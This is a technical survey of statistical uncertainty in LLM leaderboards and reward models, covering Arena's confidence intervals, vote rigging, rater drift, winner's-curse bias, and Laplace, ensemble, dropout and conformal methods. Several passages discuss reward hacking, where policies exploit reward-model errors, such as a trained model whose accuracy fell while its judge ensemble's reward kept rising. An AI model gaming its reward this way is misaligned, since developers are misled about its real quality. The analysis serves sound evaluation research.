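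Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects votes without a planned end and updates its intervals as it goes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the original statistics. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose sandwich intervals over the bootstrap because these were narrower in large samples. Their sampling rule favoured the pairs of models whose intervals would shrink most with another vote. In a replay based on 213,576 votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a set precision, while random sampling needed 6,800. The reduction was small for Bradley-Terry scores, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

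The martingale argument alone isn't enough for such a leaderboard. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly, so a rule that changes the mix of pairs also changes the scores being estimated. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, which makes every pair count equally. Their asymptotic normality result requires each pair's probability to converge and to stay above some positive number, since a pair with zero probability would need an infinite weight.

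The weights also reduce precision. If half the pairs receive 80% of the votes, weighting all pairs equally makes the estimate about as precise as one from 64% as many votes.

LMArena now computes the intervals from a closed formula. In the example that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 with an interval from 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview version scores 1098, with an interval from 1082 to 1114. The variance is six times as large for the preview, which would correspond to about a sixth as many votes. (On this scale, 400 points mean odds of ten to one.)

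Since November 2025, the leaderboard has also shown a range of ranks for each model. To compute it, Arena places one model above another only if their score intervals don't overlap. These are ordinary 95% intervals, not simultaneous ones, but the overlap rule is stricter than a test of the difference. For two equally precise, independent scores, it requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96. The Bonferroni method requires about the same gap for nine comparisons, so the rule may not be strict enough for a model with dozens of close rivals.

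According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), models usually have equal chances of appearing, though new and leading models get higher chances, and reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets these chances. Reweighting can do this only for models that could have been paired. A retired model is never paired with one released after its retirement, so comparing the two depends on common opponents and on the choice model.

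In a passage that the blogger Willison quotes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes a different complaint, that its team's open-weight model seemed to appear much less often than proprietary ones. Fewer votes widen a model's interval but don't by themselves make the interval wrong.

### How few votes can change the top ranks

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) calls a leaderboard robust if removing a given small fraction of votes cannot change which models are in the top $k$. Checking every subset of votes is infeasible, so the method uses an approximation to find the most influential votes, removes them and refits the scores. As the title indicates, removing a handful of votes can be enough to change the top models.

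The fact that removing a few votes can reverse a lead is mostly not evidence against the intervals. For two evenly matched models with 10,000 votes each, removing one vote in which the leader beat the runner-up reduces the lead by about 0.0004, and the standard error of the lead is 0.028. It takes about 70 such removals to shift the lead by one standard error, and about 140 to erase a lead that is just significant. A lead that five votes can reverse is less than a tenth of a standard error, so its interval already includes zero by a wide margin, though the published order doesn't show this.

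Deliberately false votes are more serious, because a confidence interval allows only for random variation. Adding 140 false votes has about the same effect as removing 140 real ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines such manipulation, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even an impartially run leaderboard is vulnerable as long as it relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

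Filters are only partly effective. At its stricter setting, an early detector by Chiang and colleagues caught 13 of 25 users with meaningless or repetitive prompts and flagged one of 25 normal users. They also tried tests based on fair games, like the one above, but these had too little statistical power.

### When raters' standards change

A change in what raters value alters the comparisons. If raters only become harder to please, all scores drop by the same constant and the comparisons don't change. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 in the first half of a study, but B leads A by 0.1 in the second half because raters have tired of A's style. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the study, A's fitted lead is 0.20, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.24. The interval is accurate for the study average, but it contains neither half's lead, and the fit ranks A first although raters now prefer B.

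Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* documents several changes of this kind, although most involve who votes and on what rather than individual people changing their minds. In May 2026, the leaderboard began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons, which had longer and harder prompts. Voters in these chats also favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added terms to the fit to absorb both biases but kept the new mix of prompts, so the scores now measure something slightly different.

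Discounting old votes lets the estimated scores follow such changes, but it limits their precision. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that if a fixed true score exists, a fit to all the votes converges to it, but the Elo score, which updates after each game, never does. If only the latest 1,000 votes between two models count, the standard error of the difference in their scores stays near 0.06 no matter how many votes are collected.

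To detect drift, a developer can keep showing raters the same few pairs throughout the study. Without repeated items, a change in the raters can't be distinguished from a change in the quality of the responses. Detecting a shift of 0.3 in the log-odds with 80% power takes about 700 judgments per pair in each period. The two-sample rank tests of Fan and colleagues are another option when the same items recur in both periods.

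### The winner's score is too high

Even with stable raters and a correct choice model, an ordinary confidence interval is wrong for a response chosen because its estimated reward is high. Suppose several responses have the same true reward, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.5. The developer picks the response with the highest estimate and puts an ordinary 95% interval around that estimate.

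| Candidates | Average overestimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 8% |

In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies above the true value. The problem is smaller when the responses' true rewards differ, because the winner is then more likely to have the highest true reward. With ten candidates whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, coverage is about 91%. Simultaneous intervals correct the coverage for a known list of candidates. For ten candidates, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.8.

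The same bias affects leaderboards that let companies choose among versions. LMArena lets companies privately test several unreleased variants, with at least 1,000 votes each. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the highest score will be about 17 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that published estimates significantly overstate this effect. The right remedy, which LMArena's policy includes, is to mark a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

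Policy training searches much more widely than a list of ten. Suppose responses from the reference model have normally distributed features with covariance matrix $S$. The KL-penalised objective then moves the policy's average features by $S\hat w/\beta$. The reward model puts the resulting gain at $\hat w^\top S\hat w/\beta$, but the true gain is $w^\top S\hat w/\beta$. If $\hat w$ is unbiased with covariance matrix $V$, the difference averages

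$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(SV)}{\beta}\;\ge\;\frac{2q}{n\beta}$$

for $n$ pairs from the reference model and $q$ features. With 4,096 features, 50,000 comparisons and $\beta=1$, the reward model overstates the gain by at least 0.16. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the true gain is about 1. An ordinary interval treats the policy as if the developer had fixed it in advance, and its standard error is only about 0.01. It therefore misses the true gain by some 16 standard errors, although every individual assumption about the raters holds.

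The developer can avoid this bias by training the policy on half the labels and estimating its gain with a reward model fitted to the other half. The second model's errors had no influence on the policy, so they don't systematically favour it. This still assumes that the reward is linear for the new responses, an assumption that new human labels avoid. During online training, Ziegler and colleagues showed raters screens with two responses from the original model and two from the current policy, and the raters' choices gave a direct estimate of how often the policy won. They then added these screens to the reward model's training data, so each one could serve as an independent check only once.

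## Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

The variance formula for a linear reward no longer applies when developers also train the layers that produce the features. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, but most yield a number that looks like a standard error without a proof that the resulting interval has any particular coverage.

### When the whole network learns

The linear formula can be applied to every weight in the network by replacing the feature difference $d$ with the gradient of the reward difference. It then gives an infinite variance to any response whose reward depends on directions in weight space that the comparisons don't cover. Each pairwise comparison gives information about only one direction, so $n$ comparisons cover at most $n$ directions. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian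 Preference Inference*, trained about 6 million weights on 1,400 comparisons, which left more than 99.9% of the directions with no information.

Many sets of weights produce the same rewards. If a hidden unit contributes $a\max(0,bz)$, with $z$ its input and $b$ positive, doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves the reward unchanged. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that the Fisher information matrix of a neural network is not invertible for a wide range of weights. This alone need not matter, since item scores are determined only up to an additive constant and their differences still have valid intervals.

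When the true $a$ is zero, every $b$ fits equally well, and training settles on whichever feature best matches the noise in the labels. Suppose the network could form any of 20 roughly independent features, none of which affects people's choices, and keeps the best-fitting one. An ordinary 95% interval for that feature's weight will exclude the true value of zero 64% of the time. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) call such models singular and conclude that classical inference does not apply to them.

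Early stopping adds a bias that the formula ignores, as in the PRISM fit, and the bias can be large. Suppose a weight starts at zero, its true value is four standard errors away, and training stops halfway to the maximum-likelihood estimate. The usual 95% interval, centered on the stopped estimate, then contains the true value only 47% of the time.

Sun and colleagues point out that existing large-sample results for deep regression and classification do not apply directly to Bradley-Terry reward models, in which a single network has to score both responses.

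### What a last-layer interval leaves out

Freezing every layer below the last makes the reward model linear in its features again, so the linear model's interval applies. If the developer chose the frozen network without looking at the new labels, the search over features no longer biases the result. The interval is then for the best linear function of those features and does not account for qualities of a response that the features fail to record.

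The problem is worse if the developer trains the lower layers on the labels and then treats them as fixed. Suppose that, if the whole study were repeated with new raters, a reward difference would vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 from changes in the last layer and 0.4 from changes in the features. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is 0.5. An interval that extends 1.96 × 0.3 to each side of the estimate would then contain the true difference 76% of the time instead of 95%. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists leaving out feature uncertainty as a basic limitation of last-layer methods. Cercola and colleagues' intervals are an extreme case, because they account for uncertainty in only the last layer's weights, about 512 of the 6 million trained.

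### Four ways to get a spread

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes the usual methods in a common form. Each method produces a reward $r$ and a spread $u$, which give the interval $r\pm\beta u$, but the methods differ in how they obtain $u$. The table also includes conformal methods, which use held-out labels instead and are not part of the *RewardUQ* comparison.

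| Method | Source of the spread | Meant to contain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Labels and a prior, on a frozen network | The reward | The features, prior and choice model are right |
| Last-layer Laplace | The same, after training lower layers | The reward | The learned features are also free of error |
| Ensemble | Separate training runs | The reward | The runs' errors are independent and centred on zero |
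| Monte Carlo dropout | Random removal of hidden units | The reward | Dropout imitates a Bayesian posterior |
| Conformal interval | Errors on held-out labels | Usually a new rating or choice | New cases resemble the held-out ones |

The **Laplace approximation** starts from the weights that maximise the likelihood times a Gaussian prior, and treats the uncertainty around them as normal. For a linear head its covariance matrix is the inverse of

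$$H=\sum P(1-P)\,dd^\top+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id}.$$

The sum is the information matrix of the linear model, so the interval is close to the classical one when there are many labels per feature. The last term comes from the prior. In a direction that no comparison tested, the variance is $1/\lambda$, which depends only on the prior. *RewardUQ* searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1, over which the prior standard deviation of a weight falls from about 32 to about 3. A Bayesian linear head uses this calculation on a frozen network, while last-layer Laplace can be applied after any kind of training.

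Besides intervals, a Laplace posterior can give the probability that a response's estimated advantage has the wrong sign. The advantage, which policy training often uses, is the response's reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the advantage is normally distributed under the last-layer posterior, so this probability follows from its posterior mean and standard deviation. If the mean is one standard deviation above zero, the advantage has a 16% chance of being negative.

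An **ensemble** takes $u$ to be the standard deviation of the rewards from several trained models. If the members differ only in their random seeds, $u$ measures the randomness of training and not the sampling of labels. For example, a linear head's likelihood with a prior has a single maximum, so fully trained members would be identical and $u$ would be zero, even with 50 labels. Training each member on a resampled dataset makes $u$ include sampling error, provided the developer resamples whole raters rather than individual choices when one rater's choices are related.

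Resampling cannot reveal an error that all ensemble members share. If every member overrates long answers by 0.8, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an interval of two standard deviations around the mean will almost never contain the true score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a convergence rate for the average of reward models drawn from a distribution of training runs, but averaging removes only the error that varies between runs. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), members with different pretraining are more robust under optimisation than members that differ only in fine-tuning, but some failures remain common to all. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which the spread of a reward model ensemble was only weakly related to the models' errors.

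*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with an ensemble of language models as judges. The model's accuracy rose at first and later fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because most of the judges endorsed the same faulty patterns of reasoning.

**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one trained network. It switches off each hidden unit with probability $p$, scores the response, and repeats this with new random selections. For a linear head with features $z_j$ and the usual rescaling, the variance of the scores is

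$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2z_j^2.$$

With the same weights, the dropout spread is as large after a million comparisons as after a thousand, because its formula doesn't include the number of labels. It depends directly on the dropout rate $p$, and raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1, the lowest and highest values in *RewardUQ*'s search, makes the spread 3.3 times as wide.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* tested a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights that adjust all layers), and dropout in a model trained by Direct Preference Optimization. The base models were Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that was trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout were tested only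 on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The training sets were UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and the final test was on RewardBench.

The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

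$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 480 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones. It scores 0.46. With zero-width intervals, it would be confident about every pair and score 0.40, so useful intervals raise the score. But a model with 90% accuracy and zero-width intervals scores 0.62. The ranking therefore depends heavily on accuracy.

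The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The base model's size and prior training mattered most. Both frozen-network methods did much better on Skywork than on plain Qwen3, where the two methods that adjust the language model itself were ahead. This is unsurprising, since the Skywork features already reflect about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models.

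To measure calibration, the researchers sorted predictions into bins and compared the average predicted probability in each bin with the share of pairs in which the predicted winner matched the label. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was typically below 0.10. Errors in the reward can still be large. If a response has a 70% chance of winning and the model predicts 80%, the model overestimates the reward difference by 0.54.

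A second measure penalises a bin only when the observed share falls outside the average predicted bounds. It stayed below 0.01 for the two Qwen3 models examined in detail and mostly below 0.04 elsewhere, but rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model. Bounds of 0% and 100% would score zero, so a low value doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

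The intervals have no stated confidence level. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2 for dropout and the ensemble of small networks, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. They also left the factor $P(1-P)$ out of $H$ to save computation. This factor is at most 0.25, so leaving it out shrinks the standard deviation by at least half wherever the labels outweigh the prior. With $\beta = 0.5$, an interval for a reward difference would then extend at most a quarter of a standard error to each side, which gives coverage of at most about 20%.

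The bounds for choice probabilities are instead too wide, because they add the half-widths of the two rewards. Errors common to both rewards would cancel in the difference, as in the PRISM study. *RewardUQ* partly compensates in its ensembles by penalising rewards far from zero. Without this penalty, two ensemble members could agree on every difference between rewards and still produce a large spread because one's rewards are all 5 higher. Taking the standard deviation of the difference itself would avoid both problems.

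### Using the spread to choose labels

Cercola and colleagues used their last-layer Laplace posterior to decide which responses to compare. They drew one set of weights from the posterior and picked the response those weights scored highest. They compared it with another strong response, the response that made the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, or one that balanced these two criteria. The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of human raters.

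| Labels | Random pairs | Most uncertain opponent | Even mix | Strong opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (mean of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The figures are the reward model's accuracy on test pairs. Choosing pairs actively seems to have helped, but the baseline's accuracy fell with two and a half times as many labels, so differences of a few points may be noise. With 3,500 labels, the rule that relied most on the variance gained the least. The study did not test whether the policy improved, and better accuracy wouldn't show that the intervals were correct.

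In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain at Google DeepMind. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their online method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The method used a network that models reward uncertainty to guide the choice of comparisons, but it also updated the policy continually and adjusted the training signal, so the gain cannot be attributed to the uncertainty estimates alone.

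### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by checking predictions against held-out labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to datasets in which each response has a numerical rating:

1. Train a network to predict a series of quantiles of the rating, which divide its range into bins of equal probability.
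2. For each held-out response, count how many neighbouring bins it takes to reach the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that size.
3. Choose the number of bins that is sufficient for about 90% of the held-out responses.
4. Use the narrowest block with that many bins as the interval for a new response.

The interval contains at least 90% of new ratings on average, even if the network is badly wrong. The proof requires only that the new response and the held-out responses be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Policy training breaks this condition because the trained policy produces responses unlike the held-out ones.

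The interval covers a rating, not the underlying reward. If people's ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval for the next rating has to extend about 1.6 to each side of the average, even when thousands of ratings have determined that average to within 0.02.

Pan and colleagues evaluated the method on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. The predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Each method selected its own half, so the scores depend on both the accuracy of its predictions and its choice of test cases. The results do not include the intervals' coverage.

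For training, the paper proposes giving less weight to responses with wide intervals. Its formula divides the full width of the interval, rather than half the width, by the normal multiplier, which makes the noise variance four times too large. It also treats disagreement among ratings as error in the predicted median, although the median can be precise even when people disagree. The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and the paper leaves broader evaluation in online training to future work.

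Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, quantify uncertainty in the reward itself. They first construct a conformal set of likely choices for a pair, which misses the actual choice with probability at most $\gamma$. They then keep every reward difference under which the choice falls in this set with probability at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$. If the true difference is excluded for some pair, that pair's choice falls outside the set with probability above $\gamma/\alpha$. Since the overall probability of a choice falling outside is at most $\gamma$, the true difference is excluded for at most a share $\alpha$ of pairs.

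The guarantee requires a correct choice model and gives little information about a single pair. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$, if the set contains only "A wins", we can conclude that A's reward is higher by at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the set contains both outcomes, the reward difference could have any value. More labels cannot narrow either result to a short interval around an estimate.

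### Checking coverage without the true reward

No dataset of human choices records the true reward, so nobody can measure directly how often an interval contains it. Conformal sets for ratings or choices avoid this problem because they cover outcomes that can be observed. For example, on human preferences from HelpSteer2, nominal 90% sets from *LatentCP-DPO* contained the actual choice 89% of the time, but they had to include both outcomes for about two thirds of the pairs.

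For rewards, the closest substitute is many labels on the same choice set. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response, and the share of 100 raters who prefer it estimates this well. Suppose a reward model gives a standard error of 0.2 for its reward differences, but its real errors are twice as large. On evenly matched pairs, the log-odds estimated from 100 raters also have a standard error of 0.2. The squared gap between predicted and observed log-odds would average 0.08 if the model's standard error were correct, but it will average 0.20. About 15 pairs would be enough to detect this if the errors were independent, but the same weights produce them all, so a proper test needs several separately trained models. A rougher test could use the Community Alignment prompts that many people judged.

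A check that takes less computation is to split the raters into two halves and repeat the entire training on each. If each half's model predicts a pair's score difference with a standard error of 0.3, the gap between the two predictions should have a standard deviation of about 0.42. A larger spread means that the intervals omit a source of variation, such as changes in the learned features. Errors common to both halves cancel, so the check tests whether the intervals are wide enough but not whether they are centred correctly.

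*LatentCP-DPO* measures how often its sets contain the true rewards by assigning known rewards to responses from the Nectar dataset and simulating Plackett-Luce rankings from them. The sets did so 97.5% of the time against a target of 70%, and about 98% when the simulation swapped two neighbouring responses in a tenth of the rankings. The method is therefore very cautious under mild errors in the choice model. Simulations can't show how it would perform with human raters, who may depart from the model in ways the simulation didn't include.

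The most common proxy is the calibration of choice probabilities. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested it for best-of-four choices on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, though not always. They also show that a model can be calibrated for pairs but not for choices among more items. Suppose all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives probability 1/3 to each of the orders (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives item 2 a 1/6 chance of being the top choice when the true chance is 1/3.

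A reward interval can be wrong even when the model is perfectly calibrated in the right format. Suppose half of all pairs have a clearly better response that 90% of people choose, the other half are evenly matched, and the reward model's features can't distinguish the two kinds. The model gives its predicted winner a 70% chance in every pair, and people choose that response 70% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero. After many labels, its interval for the reward difference might run from 0.80 to 0.90, but the true difference is 2.20 for half the pairs and 0 for the rest. The interval's coverage is therefore zero, and *RewardUQ*'s measure for bounds would not detect this error either.

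A model can predict the correct choice probability for every pair and still get the average reward difference among raters wrong. If response A's reward exceeds B's by 3 for half of the raters and falls short by 1 for the others, 61% choose A. A model that predicts exactly 61% has a reward difference of 0.45, while the raters' average difference is 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying such a mixture of raters requires rankings of at least three responses.

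A reward model can also fail a calibration test even when its confidence intervals have correct coverage. Suppose all responses are equally good and the estimated score differences have a standard error of 0.5. Ordinary 95% intervals then contain the true difference of zero 95% of the time. But for a pair with an estimated difference of 0.5, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response 62% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.
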